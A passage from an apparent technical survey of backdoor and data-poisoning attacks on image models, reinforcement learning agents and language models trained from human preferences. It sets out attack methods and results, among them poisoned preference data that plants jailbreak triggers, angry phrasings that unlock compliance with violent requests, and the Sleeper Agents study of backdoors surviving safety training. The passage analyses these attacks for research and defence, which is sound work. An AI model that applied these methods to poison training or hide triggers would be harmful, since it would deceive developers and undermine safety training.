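Complementary learning alone gave the lowest attack success rates but substantially reduced accuracy. Mixing recovered much of the lost accuracy. With the full defence, accuracy on CIFAR-100 still fell by 5.7 points, although the abstract says the defence does not sacrifice accuracy on clean data. On some datasets accuracy rose. With FlexMatch, a variant of FixMatch, it went from 87.8% to 93.1% on the higher-resolution STL10 images.

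Wang and colleagues chose the blur after examining the triggers that worked best in earlier attacks, so it may be less useful against other triggers. Complementary learning does not depend on how the trigger looks, and it also worked without blurring, which suggests that the defence does more than filter out one pattern.

### Tying a trigger to a class without labels

Contrastive learning removes labels from the main stage of training altogether. The training program makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of each image, usually by cropping out different parts. A network called an encoder turns each view into a list of numbers, its embedding. If $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the embeddings of two views of image $i$, a common loss for that image is

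$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i')/T}}{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i')/T}+\sum_k e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/T}},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, the $z_k$ are embeddings of other images and $T$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. The loss falls when the two views become more alike and when the other images become less like them. Some versions, such as BYOL and SimSiam, only bring the two views together and use other means to stop every image from getting the same embedding.

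The encoder tends to place pictures of dogs near one another because they share features. A developer can then freeze the encoder and train a simple classifier on its embeddings with a small labelled dataset. To plant a backdoor, the attacker has to make the encoder place triggered images near the target class. The developer's classifier will then give those images the target label, even if its own training data is clean.

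SSL-Backdoor, one of the first attacks of this kind, pastes a patch on unlabelled images of the target class and relies on the encoder to associate the patch with that class. This is similar to clean-label poisoning, but without a label to connect the patch to the class. The lack of labels also affects the kind of backdoor that results. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found that in supervised training, networks learn a clear trigger from the poisoned examples and the ordinary task from the clean ones, largely independently. In contrastive learning, the backdoor works by mixing the trigger's features with those of the target class, which makes the two harder to separate.

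### Using the victim's own loss

An attacker who controls training can add an auxiliary objective that moves triggered images towards the target class directly. BadEncoder does this. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, write the essential part of its loss as

$$L=L_{\text{contrastive}}+\Big[1-\cos\big(f(\tau(x)),\,f(x_r)\big)\Big],$$

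where $f$ is the encoder, $\tau(x)$ an arbitrary image with the trigger and $x_r$ an image of the target class.

They point out that the added term does two things. Let $a$ be the part of the triggered image's embedding that points in the same direction as the target image's, and $b$ the length of the part at right angles to it. When $a$ is positive, the cosine is

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}.$$

With $a=0.6$ and $b=0.8$, it is 0.6. Doubling $a$ or halving $b$ raises it to 0.83. The term therefore strengthens the target's features and suppresses the image's other features. If a panda carries the trigger, the encoder has to suppress the panda's features, which pasting a trigger on target images never trains it to do.

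Chen and colleagues' attack, Noisy Alignment, aims for the same effect by poisoning only the data. Each poisoned image combines a picture of the target class with a triggered picture of something else. When the victim's training program takes two random crops of this image, one may show the target and the other the triggered picture. The contrastive loss then treats the crops as two views of the same thing and makes their embeddings alike, much as the auxiliary objective would.

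The table shows the ASR on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, for four versions of contrastive learning. The data-only attacks used about 650 poisoned images, roughly 0.5% of the data. CTRL hides its trigger in the image's frequencies, CorruptEncoder+ also relies on random crops, and BLTO trains a network to generate its trigger.

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
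| SSL-Backdoor | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CTRL | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| BLTO | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
| BadEncoder (controls training) | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.2% | 95.1% |

Noisy Alignment did best among the data-only attacks on three of the four versions. BLTO had a higher ASR on BYOL, but part of it did not come from a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, BLTO's trigger had an ASR of about 99% on poisoned encoders and 80% to 90% on encoders that had never seen poisoned data, because the trigger looks so much like the target class that an ordinary encoder confuses them. A backdoor is by definition caused by training, so only the increase from poisoning should count. Chen and colleagues put this increase at 9 to 18 points.

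Images paired with captions are easier to poison, because the caption works much like a label. Chen and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on 50,000 pairs, 250 of them poisoned. When they put the trigger on images of the target class and kept their matching captions, much as in clean-label poisoning, the ASR was 87.1%. When they put it on other images and gave those the target class's captions, much as in dirty-label poisoning, the ASR was 100%.

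Because the attack relies on random crops, restricting them can defend against it. When Chen and colleagues required each crop to cover at least 80% of the image, two crops could no longer show the two halves separately, and the ASR fell from 82.3% to 0.5%. This supports their explanation of the attack. However, the restriction also reduced ordinary accuracy from 66.1% to 42.9%, because contrastive learning depends on varied crops. Training a new encoder to imitate the poisoned one on clean images also reduced the ASR to below 1%, again with a large loss of accuracy.

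### Six attacks under one protocol

Attacks on contrastive learning are sensitive to the test conditions. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) compared six data-only attacks under the same conditions. Dai, Gao and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, chose "truck" as the target class and trained a ResNet18 encoder for 600 passes through the data with each of the four versions. The table sets their CIFAR-10 results beside those of Chen and colleagues. Each range covers the four versions, and guessing would give about 10%.

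| Attack | Chen and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 40% to 69% | 13% to 39% |
| CTRL | 11% to 22% | 10% to 98% |
| BLTO | 99% | 91% to 93% |
| Noisy Alignment | 73% to 86% | 88% to nearly 100% |
| PoisonedEncoder | Not tested | About 10% |
| CorruptEncoder | Not reported | About 10% |

Both studies found that Noisy Alignment works well, which is the most reliable result here. They disagree about much of the rest, and one reason may be that they used different amounts of poison. Chen and colleagues describe about 2,500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images as 0.5% of the data, but 2,500 out of 50,000 is 5%. If the count is right, their test of SSL-Backdoor used five times as much poison as Dai and colleagues' test did. The amount of poison cannot explain why Noisy Alignment did better in the later test. For CTRL, the difference may come from how the training program alters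 the images. Chen and colleagues found that leaving out blurring, a common alteration, raised CTRL's ASR to between 40% and 81%. The BLTO rates in the later test do not appear to be corrected for the trigger's effect on clean encoders.

The two attacks that failed, PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder, assume that the target class is missing from the unlabelled data. The encoder then learns the class only from the poisoned images, so these largely determine how it represents the class and can tie the class to the trigger. But CIFAR-10 contains thousands of clean images of trucks. Dai and colleagues conclude that these interfere with the association, much as clean images of the target class compete with the trigger in clean-label poisoning.

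Clean trucks probably don't fully explain the result, because Noisy Alignment also relies on random crops and worked on the same dataset. It may have worked because it pushes the model to suppress the triggered picture's other features. PoisonedEncoder was also designed to make the model misclassify particular images chosen in advance, so a test that puts a trigger on arbitrary images suits it poorly.

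Results on CIFAR-10 did not always hold for larger images. On ImageNet-100, Dai and colleagues found that SSL-Backdoor and CTRL hardly worked, while Noisy Alignment's success rate stayed close to 100% on three versions and was about 85% on MoCo v2. Chen and colleagues reported much higher rates for SSL-Backdoor on the same dataset, so results can depend heavily on the set-up.

A backdoor that seldom changes the final label can still be detected in the encoder. Dai and colleagues noticed that the encoder's representations of triggered images cluster together regardless of what the images show, and propose using this as evidence that someone trained on a protected dataset.

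### Poisoning only the labels

In the reverse case, the attacker can change labels but not images, as a group of paid annotators could, so the trigger never appears in the training data. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attack called FLIP can still implant a backdoor.

They first trained a network with an ordinary backdoor, using triggered images and wrong labels, and saved its parameters along the way. They then searched for labels on clean images that would move a network's parameters in the same direction. Starting from saved parameters $\theta_k$, let $\theta_{k+1}$ be the result of one step on the triggered data and $\phi_{k+1}$ the result of one step on clean images with the new labels. The search minimises

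$$\frac{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\rVert^2}.$$

If this were zero at every step, training on the clean images would produce the same backdoored network. The match is imperfect in practice, and annotators can give each image only one class, so the researchers changed only the labels for which the search most strongly favoured a wrong class.

With 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels changed, a trigger of faint stripes made a ResNet-32 misclassify 99.4% of trucks, while accuracy on images without the trigger fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. A pattern in the four corners reached 95.3% with only 300 labels changed, but a trigger of three altered pixels reached just 21.2% with 1,000. These figures are averages over ten runs. The three-pixel trigger may have done worse because clean photographs contain too little that resembles it, so no choice of labels could imitate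 its effect.

Changing labels at random, or on the images most similar to the trigger, required about ten times as many changes as FLIP and reduced ordinary accuracy more. FLIP's best results assume that the attacker knows the victim's images and network, and that the trigger will appear only on trucks. Labels designed for a ResNet-32 still gave a 98% attack success rate on a ResNet-18 with 1,500 changes. The rate was 40% on a large pretrained vision transformer with only its last layer retrained.

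A similar risk arises in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's predictions on clean images. Jha and colleagues found that an ordinary backdoor does not pass to the student, whose ASR was 0.2% compared with the teacher's 99.9%. When they adapted FLIP to choose the teacher's probabilities instead of single labels, the backdoor did transfer. Distilling on clean images therefore does not protect against a teacher whose predictions someone has designed to implant a backdoor.

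### Which loss-based methods have researchers tested?

Auxiliary objectives have the best support here, and the evidence comes from BadEncoder's results in contrastive learning. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) also describes attacks that control training as more effective and easier to transfer. However, Noisy Alignment, which only poisons the data, had a higher ASR than BadEncoder on CIFAR-10 for three of the four versions of contrastive learning. The objective in Chen and colleagues' comparison gives the contrastive and alignment terms equal weight, so the comparison does not show whether another weight, or automatic balancing with MGDA, would do better.

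The semi-supervised experiments tested none of these methods, because their attackers could only supply unlabelled images. In the nearest test, Shejwalkar and colleagues repeated some poisoned images while keeping the poisoned share, copies included, at 0.2% of the data. This raised the ASR from 81.5% to 84.3% with one training method and from 87.9% to 89.1% with another, and the gain depended heavily on the number of copies. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a larger loss weight, because with a fixed poisoned share, repeating some images also meant using fewer distinct ones.

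Judging by the FixMatch loss, giving poisoned images more weight would have a limited effect. Multiplying an image's loss by 100 changes nothing while the model's confidence is below the threshold, because $m_i$ is zero. Above the threshold, the weight can help only if the pseudo-label is the target label; otherwise it strengthens the wrong association. An attacker who controls training could avoid this problem by assigning the target label directly, but that turns the task back into supervised poisoning.

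Two other forms of weak supervision seem to have no published backdoor experiments. With partial labels, each example comes with several candidate labels, only one of which is correct. *Adversary-Aware Partial label learning with Label distillation* (2023) addresses a privacy threat rather than backdoors, and protects the true labels by adding random candidates. With bag-level labels, one label covers a whole group of examples, such as all the frames of a video. Researchers have fooled such classifiers by altering inputs after training, without a backdoor. In both settings, the model has to infer which label or example matters, so the pseudo-label results may predict how well backdoors would work better than results from ordinary supervised training do.

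## Do the methods work when the model learns from rewards or preferences?

In reinforcement learning, training provides neither correct answers nor pseudo-labels. The model, called an agent, observes a state, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. It learns a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

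$$r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots,\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

A reward is a weaker signal than a label because it scores the agent's action without identifying the correct one. The label "5" identifies which of a network's ten outputs should increase, whatever the network guessed. After a reward of 0.2, the agent has to try other actions to find out whether any would have earned more. Rewards may also arrive late. If a chess program receives its only reward when it loses after forty moves, the training algorithm has to determine which moves caused the loss.

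To plant a backdoor, an attacker therefore has to make the target action appear to earn the most total reward over time whenever the trigger is present.

### A bonus that later rewards outweigh

Early attacks such as TrojDRL put the trigger into some of the agent's observations and replaced the reward at those steps with a fixed bonus $c$ for the target action and a penalty $-c$ for any other. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) gives a two-action example where this can fail. The target action ends the episode with no reward. The other action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, for a return of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 when $\gamma=0.99$.

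Suppose that the trigger appears only in the starting state. With the bonus and the penalty, the two actions are worth

$$Q(\text{target})=c,\qquad Q(\text{other})=-c+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The target action is better only if $c$ exceeds 49.5, so a bonus of 1, the largest natural reward in this environment, is far too small.

A larger bonus does not always help. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved this with two small environments. In one, the return from the wrong action grows with the bonus and exceeds $2c$ once $\gamma$ is above 0.5, so no value of $c$ is large enough. In the other, the bonus makes the agent prefer a slow route to a fast one, which harms its ordinary performance.

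### A reward that cancels the future

SleeperNets replaces the fixed bonus with a reward that adapts to what comes next. Let $V(s')$ be the return that the agent can expect from the next state $s'$ under its current policy. In a triggered state, the reward for action $a$ is

$$R'=\mathbf 1[a=\text{target}]-\gamma V(s'),$$

where the first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus $\gamma V(s')$, so the future cancels:

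$$Q(a)=\mathbf 1[a=\text{target}]-\gamma V(s')+\gamma V(s')=\mathbf 1[a=\text{target}].$$

In the two-action example, the state that gives a reward of 1 per step has a value of 100. The other action now gets an immediate reward of −99, which offsets the 99 in later rewards, so its value is 0, compared with 1 for the target action. The attack also corrects the reward on the step before each triggered state so that the trigger does not change the value of ordinary states.

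Rathbun and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for the poisoned environment always takes the target action when the trigger is present and remains optimal on ordinary states. The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally, that each one corresponds to exactly one ordinary state, and that the attacker knows the value of every state. It also puts no limit on the size of the rewards. The guarantee applies to the optimal policy, which a real training run may not reach.

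The attacker needs access to the machine that runs the training. The attack edits the record of each finished episode before the agent learns from it, and estimates the values from the rewards that actually followed. Two constants scale the bonus and the subtracted future value. They work much like a loss weight, since larger constants strengthen the backdoor but can make the rewards harder for the network to learn.

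The researchers tested the attack on six tasks, including two Atari games, simulated driving and bitcoin trading. Its attack success rate (ASR), averaged over three seeds, was 100% on every task, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's return. Across the tasks, the ASR of a simplified version of one older attack ranged from 57% to 99.8%, and that of a simplified version of another ranged from 0.2% to 99.3%. The researchers tried two bonus sizes for each attack and reported the better result.

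One test suggests that the adaptive term does not always explain SleeperNets' advantage over TrojDRL. The test used a task where a car merges into highway traffic, and set the constant for the future value to zero, which leaves a fixed bonus in triggered states. SleeperNets still reached an ASR of nearly 100% with 0.5% of the steps poisoned, while TrojDRL reached 57% with a bonus twice as large. The remaining differences are that SleeperNets edits whole episodes after they end and corrects the preceding reward.

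The attack also stopped poisoning whenever the current ASR was 100%, much like a loss weight that drops to zero once the backdoor works. In the Atari game Breakout, this reduced the share of poisoned steps to 0.001%.

### Keeping rewards within their natural range

A reward of −99 is easy to notice in an environment where rewards run from 0 to 1. Many training programs also clip or rescale rewards, which would remove most of its effect. In the two-action example, an attacker who keeps rewards within that range can make the target action worth at most 1, compared with 99 for the other action. Some versions of TrojDRL force the agent to take the target action more often during training, but this does not change how much that action is worth.

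Rathbun and colleagues' "inception" attack changes the recorded action instead. Suppose the agent took the other action and then earned 99. The attacker alters the record to include the trigger in the starting state, the target action in place of the real one, and a reward of 1. The agent then learns that the target action is worth $1+99=100$ when the trigger is present, compared with 99 for the other action. Overwriting the action resembles dirty-label poisoning, but the poisoned record also needs a good outcome. The researchers' version, Q-Incept, therefore trains a second network to estimate which actions turned out unusually well or badly.

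The comparison covers three attacks on seven tasks, with all rewards kept within the observed range. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over five seeds at the higher of two poisoning rates.

| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
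| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The reward limit removes most of SleeperNets' advantage over the older attack. Breakout is an exception, probably because a single action seldom matters there and few later rewards compete with the bonus. In Frogger, by contrast, one wrong move can end the game. A higher poisoning rate did not always help. SleeperNets' ASR in Frogger fell from 45.9% to zero when the rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3%.

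Without the change of action, Q-Incept's attack success rate on CAGE-2 fell below 5%, so changing the action matters more than which steps are poisoned or the size of the rewards. Highway Merge remained difficult even with a tenth of the steps poisoned, and its results varied widely between seeds. The researchers suggest that this is partly because all its rewards are positive, so the attack cannot impose a penalty, and because a crash ends the episode immediately.

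### Attacks that leave the rewards alone

An attacker who supplies only the simulator in which an agent trains may be unable to change or even see the rewards, because the victim's own code often computes them. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that such an attacker can still implant a backdoor. Their attack, Daze, works because acting at random is a poor strategy in almost any task. If the agent chooses any other action than the target action when the trigger appears, the simulator carries out random actions for several steps, and the agent's unaltered rewards fall. If the agent chooses the target action, the simulator does not carry it out and returns the agent to the ordinary state without penalty. The agent therefore learns that the target action is the safest response to the trigger, although that action may cause a crash outside the simulator.

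With 1% of the steps triggered, Daze reached an attack success rate of 92% to 98.5% on three simulated robot-control tasks. The researchers' adaptations of two older attacks, SleeperNets and TrojDRL, reached at most 7.5% and 65.5%, but those attacks were not designed for the continuous actions these tasks use. The trigger was also about as clear as possible, an extra number in the agent's observation. On four Atari games, Daze reached 97.6% to 99.9%, close to the rates of attacks that control the rewards.

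Rathbun and colleagues report no loss of ordinary performance on the robot-control tasks, although the average return on one task fell by 6%, which could be chance. On Atari, they report better ordinary scores for their attack than for Q-Incept, with both at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. However, their Q-Incept scores are identical to those in the 2025 paper at rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, so the two attacks may not have used the same poisoning rate.

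The researchers then transferred poisoned policies to two real robots, a small wheeled Turtlebot and a Fetch robot that carried a ball to a table. The trigger made the Turtlebot drive forward into another robot at a crossing and made the Fetch robot turn sharply and drop the ball. So the backdoors can still work on hardware, but the success rates of 92% and 93% for these tasks were measured in simulation.

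In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured their attack's success on a physical robot, a TurtleBot3 that steered with a camera and a laser distance sensor. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. The patch affects only the camera image, while the laser readings vary from run to run, so the same patch can appear in very different observations. Their attack, DGBA, trains the policy on many variations of the patch and poisons the steps that most affect learning.

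With 5% of the steps poisoned, DGBA had an attack success rate (ASR) of 83.5%, meaning the robot carried out the target behaviour in that share of trials with the patch. The ASR was 57.0% for BadRL, an older attack, 34.5% for TrojDRL and 21.3% for SleeperNets. Without the patch, the robot trained with DGBA reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a clean policy. Using one fixed patch in training lowered DGBA's ASR to 43.4%. Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 15% increased the ASR from 83.5% to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of trials without the patch.

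DGBA leaves the rewards unchanged and does not rely on them to teach the backdoor. It adds a supervised loss, with a default weight of 1, that directly compares the robot's speed and turning with the target behaviour. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can alter only a small share of the training data, but adding this loss requires control over the training. None of their ablations removes this loss, so its contribution to the high ASR is unknown.

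### Learning from human preferences

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning to make replies more helpful or less harmful. Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, so people compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Training then has two stages.

In the first stage, the developers train a reward model $r(x,y)$, a network that scores reply $y$ to prompt $x$. For a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$, the loss is

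$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss falls as the chosen reply's score rises above the rejected reply's. An annotator who adds a trigger to a prompt and marks the wrong reply as preferred creates the equivalent of a dirty-label example.

In the second stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes replies and the reward model scores them. Training raises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. The usual algorithm is PPO, which improves the policy in small steps.

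### Where the backdoor can get lost

An attacker who poisons the comparisons does not choose the replies that the policy writes in the second stage. If the policy never writes the target reply, the reward model cannot reward it.

The penalty adds another obstacle. If training reached the exact optimum, the odds of the target reply $y_t$ against an ordinary reply $y_o$ would be

$$\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi(y_o)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_t)}{\pi_0(y_o)}\;e^{\,(r(y_t)-r(y_o))/\beta}.$$

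Suppose that the original model is a thousand times more likely to write the ordinary reply than the target reply, that the reward model scores the target reply 0.3 higher, and that $\beta=0.1$. Training then multiplies the odds of the target reply by $e^3\approx20$, so the ordinary reply is still fifty times more likely. The backdoored reward model ranks the two replies as the attacker wants, but the policy almost never shows the target behaviour. Ranking accuracy does not measure the size of the score difference, which affects how much training changes the odds.

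Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested both stages. They added a trigger word to a random share of the prompts in a public dataset of harmlessness comparisons and swapped the preferred and rejected replies to those prompts. They wanted the model to comply with any harmful request that contained the trigger. The table shows how often reward models of two sizes scored the harmless reply higher when the trigger was present.

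| Poisoning rate | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Accuracy without the trigger stayed between 74% and 77% in all the poisoned models. A trigger that reversed every judgement would lower accuracy to about 26% rather than zero, because it would also reverse the reward models' ordinary mistakes. If the trigger was equally likely to reverse right and wrong judgements, it reversed about 65% of the smaller model's judgements at the lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%, and about 95% at 5%.

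Backdooring the policy took about ten times as much poison as the lowest rate that affected the reward model. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared with 5% of the comparisons poisoned but not with 4%, and it was stronger at 10%. The researchers measured success by the average score a clean reward model gave to replies to 224 test prompts, so there is no ASR to compare with other experiments.

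The number of triggered prompts may explain part of the gap. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 212 comparisons are poisoned. If the policy writes one reply to each triggered prompt and 1% of those replies show the target behaviour, it produces about two such replies in a pass through the data. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it produces about 21. This calculation, like the experiment, assumes that developers use the same prompts in both stages. If the second stage used other prompts, the trigger might never appear while the policy is trained.

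At a poisoning rate of 3%, the attack succeeded when the second stage lasted two passes instead of one, though the backdoor was weaker than with 5% and one pass. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy sees. However, the reward model trained with 3% poisoned data was also weaker, which could explain the difference. Souly and colleagues varied the size of the clean dataset for ordinary fine-tuning, but Rando and Tramèr did not, so their results do not separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned examples. A rate of 3% was also enough when all the poisoned comparisons concerned murder, but the backdoor then worked poorly on other topics.

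Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data, without the second stage, did not produce a backdoor that worked on new prompts and topics. Reinforcement learning is therefore harder to poison in this setting, but when the poisoning succeeds, it can extend the target behaviour to more prompts and topics.

### Longer answers and brand names

Other experiments also found that an attack can succeed in the reward model but fail in the policy. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes RankPoison, which reverses selected comparisons so that a model writes longer answers. It favours pairs with a large difference in length whose reversal does little damage to safety training. With 1% of the comparisons reversed, fewer than half of the model's answers were longer than a clean model's, and the attack needed at least 3% to work. These runs tested a general change of behaviour with no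 trigger, so they don't measure how much poison a backdoor needs.

In a separate test with 5% of the data poisoned, the trigger was a question that began with "How". The poisoned model's answers were longer than the clean model's for 70.15% of these questions and 54.37% of other questions. This is a weak backdoor, since the average answer grew by 24% with the trigger but also by 14% without it. The share of harmful answers to questions without the trigger also rose, from 8.5% to 14.3%.

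In the runs without a trigger, Wang and colleagues also varied how long they trained the reward model. Training it for one pass gave it the strongest preference for long answers, but the policy trained with it then produced the shortest answers. An attacker who chose the training length by testing only the reward model would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, measured what each training stage has to contribute. They poisoned preference data so that a model would mention a named company or group favourably or unfavourably. This is not a backdoor because it has no trigger, but how the effect passes between stages is still relevant. They used the poisoned data in both the initial supervised training and the training of the reward model. The second stage used Best-of-N instead of PPO. For each prompt, the model wrote 32 replies and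 the reward model picked the best. They then fine-tuned the model on the chosen replies, and repeated this process three times.

The poisoning succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, name and sentiment. Success meant that the desired mentions increased and appeared in at least 10% of replies. In ten of the 12 combinations with favourable sentiment, nearly every reply contained the desired mention. The attack generally failed when the reward model scored the poisoned reply above a good ordinary one less than 82.8% of the time, although one combination succeeded at 71.4%. It always succeeded when more than 5.3% of the model's samples contained the desired mention before the second stage.

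The Pass@k formula for repeated attempts shows why the starting rate matters so much. At 5.3% per reply, the chance of at least one mention in 32 replies is

$$1-(1-0.053)^{32}\approx 0.82.$$

At a starting rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 3%, so the reward model usually has no poisoned reply to choose. When Baumgärtner and colleagues let a clean reward model choose among the poisoned model's replies, it rarely picked one containing a mention until most of the replies did. They suggest using data from different sources for the supervised training and the reward model, so that a single poisoned dataset cannot affect both.

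### Preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO's loss raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measured against the original model. The poisoned replies are already in the data, so the policy does not have to produce them by chance, and there is no separate reward model that could learn the backdoor without passing it on to the policy. This makes DPO closer to ordinary training on poisoned data.

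In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used DPO to plant a backdoor triggered by a whole family of phrasings. The model is meant to comply with violent requests when the user also sounds angry. They generated more than 5,000 angry expressions with a language model and kept 560 of them for testing. They measured success separately on expressions from the training data and on unseen ones, to check whether the backdoor depended on a few memorised sentences. They report that choosing training expressions to represent the whole family made the backdoor work much better on unseen expressions than fixed-trigger attacks did.

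### Rewards from automatic checks

Some developers replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on a program. This removes the annotators who could reverse comparisons and the reward model that could hide a preference for the target behaviour. An attacker might still control the problems, the checking code or any environment in which the model acts. Daze shows that a backdoor can be implanted without tampering with the rewards, though its experiments used games and robots, not language models.

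### What replaces the loss weight?

Each of these attacks has some quantity that sets how strongly training favours the target behaviour, but few explicitly weight the loss on poisoned examples.

| Training | What plays the part of a loss weight | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed rewards | The size of the bonus and of the subtracted future value | Clipping and the natural range of rewards |
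| Inception | How good the outcomes are that the record credits to the target action | The agent must first achieve good outcomes |
| Daze | The number of random steps after the agent ignores the target action | Random actions must be costly in the task |
| DGBA | A multiplier on the target loss | The attacker must control the training |
| Reward model | The share of reversed comparisons | The number of comparisons an annotator can supply |
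| Policy trained with PPO | The score difference divided by $\beta$, and the number of triggered prompts | The policy must sometimes write the target reply |
| DPO | The share of reversed comparisons | The amount of data the attacker can alter |

Someone who controls the training can mostly avoid the obstacles between the two preference stages by training the policy directly on the target replies. An annotator, who cannot do this, can reverse more comparisons, but the developer chooses $\beta$, the second-stage prompts and the length of training, and these choices can determine whether a backdoor in the reward model reaches the policy.

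## Does a backdoor survive further training?

A backdoor that fires every time when implanting ends may still disappear when someone trains the model again. A company that downloads a backdoored model may fine-tune it on its own data, and a developer whose pretraining data contained poison will put the model through several more stages of training. Persistence is how much of the backdoor remains afterwards. Researchers often express it as a ratio:

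$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{ASR after further training}}{\text{ASR when implanting ended}}.$$

The persistence ratio can make a weak backdoor look strong. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that edits a model's parameters directly. They reported 100% persistence on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but the attack success rate (ASR) was only 49% before further training and 55% afterwards.

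### Why clean training may leave a backdoor alone

A small training step on clean data weakens the backdoor only if the gradient of the clean loss conflicts with the gradient of the backdoor loss. Any conflict tends to be small for two reasons. First, the clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so parameters that act only when the trigger is present receive no gradient. Second, the model already answers clean prompts well, so the gradient for the other parameters is small.

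Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, whether or not the trigger appears in the training data, but it has very little effect in ordinary fine-tuning. With the AdamW optimiser, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01, a thousand steps shrink a parameter that receives no gradient by only 0.02%.

Clean training still disturbs the backdoor somewhat, because the trigger shares parameters with ordinary features. The amount of disturbance depends partly on how far training moves those parameters. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) compares clean LoRA updates with the original weights in BERT and RoBERTa models, measuring the size of each by its largest singular value, which is the most that a matrix can stretch an input. This value was much smaller for the updates than for the weights, so the updates left the model's strongest patterns, including the poisoned ones,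 nearly intact.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known study of backdoor persistence in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). A later Alignment Forum post, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, describes the study's design and findings. The model repeated a short hostile sentence when a tag suggesting deployment came before the user's prompt, and otherwise behaved normally. The backdoor survived all three kinds of safety training that Hubinger and colleagues tried: reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, supervised fine-tuning on examples of such behaviour, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour.

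Larger models kept the backdoor better, although the study compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. The backdoor also persisted more when the model had learned from answers written after step-by-step reasoning, with the reasoning removed. Hubinger and colleagues' results became evidence for the wider worry that a model with an undesirable goal could keep it through safety training.

The post reports a replication with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained five backdoored models, all of which produced the hostile sentence on every triggered prompt. They then fine-tuned each one on general instructions without the trigger, using answers written by another model. One version of the training data had ordinary helpful answers, and the other had answers written like a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model did not become much worse at knowledge,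 mathematics and instruction-following.

| Model | Learned from answers written after reasoning? | Optimiser for implanting | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
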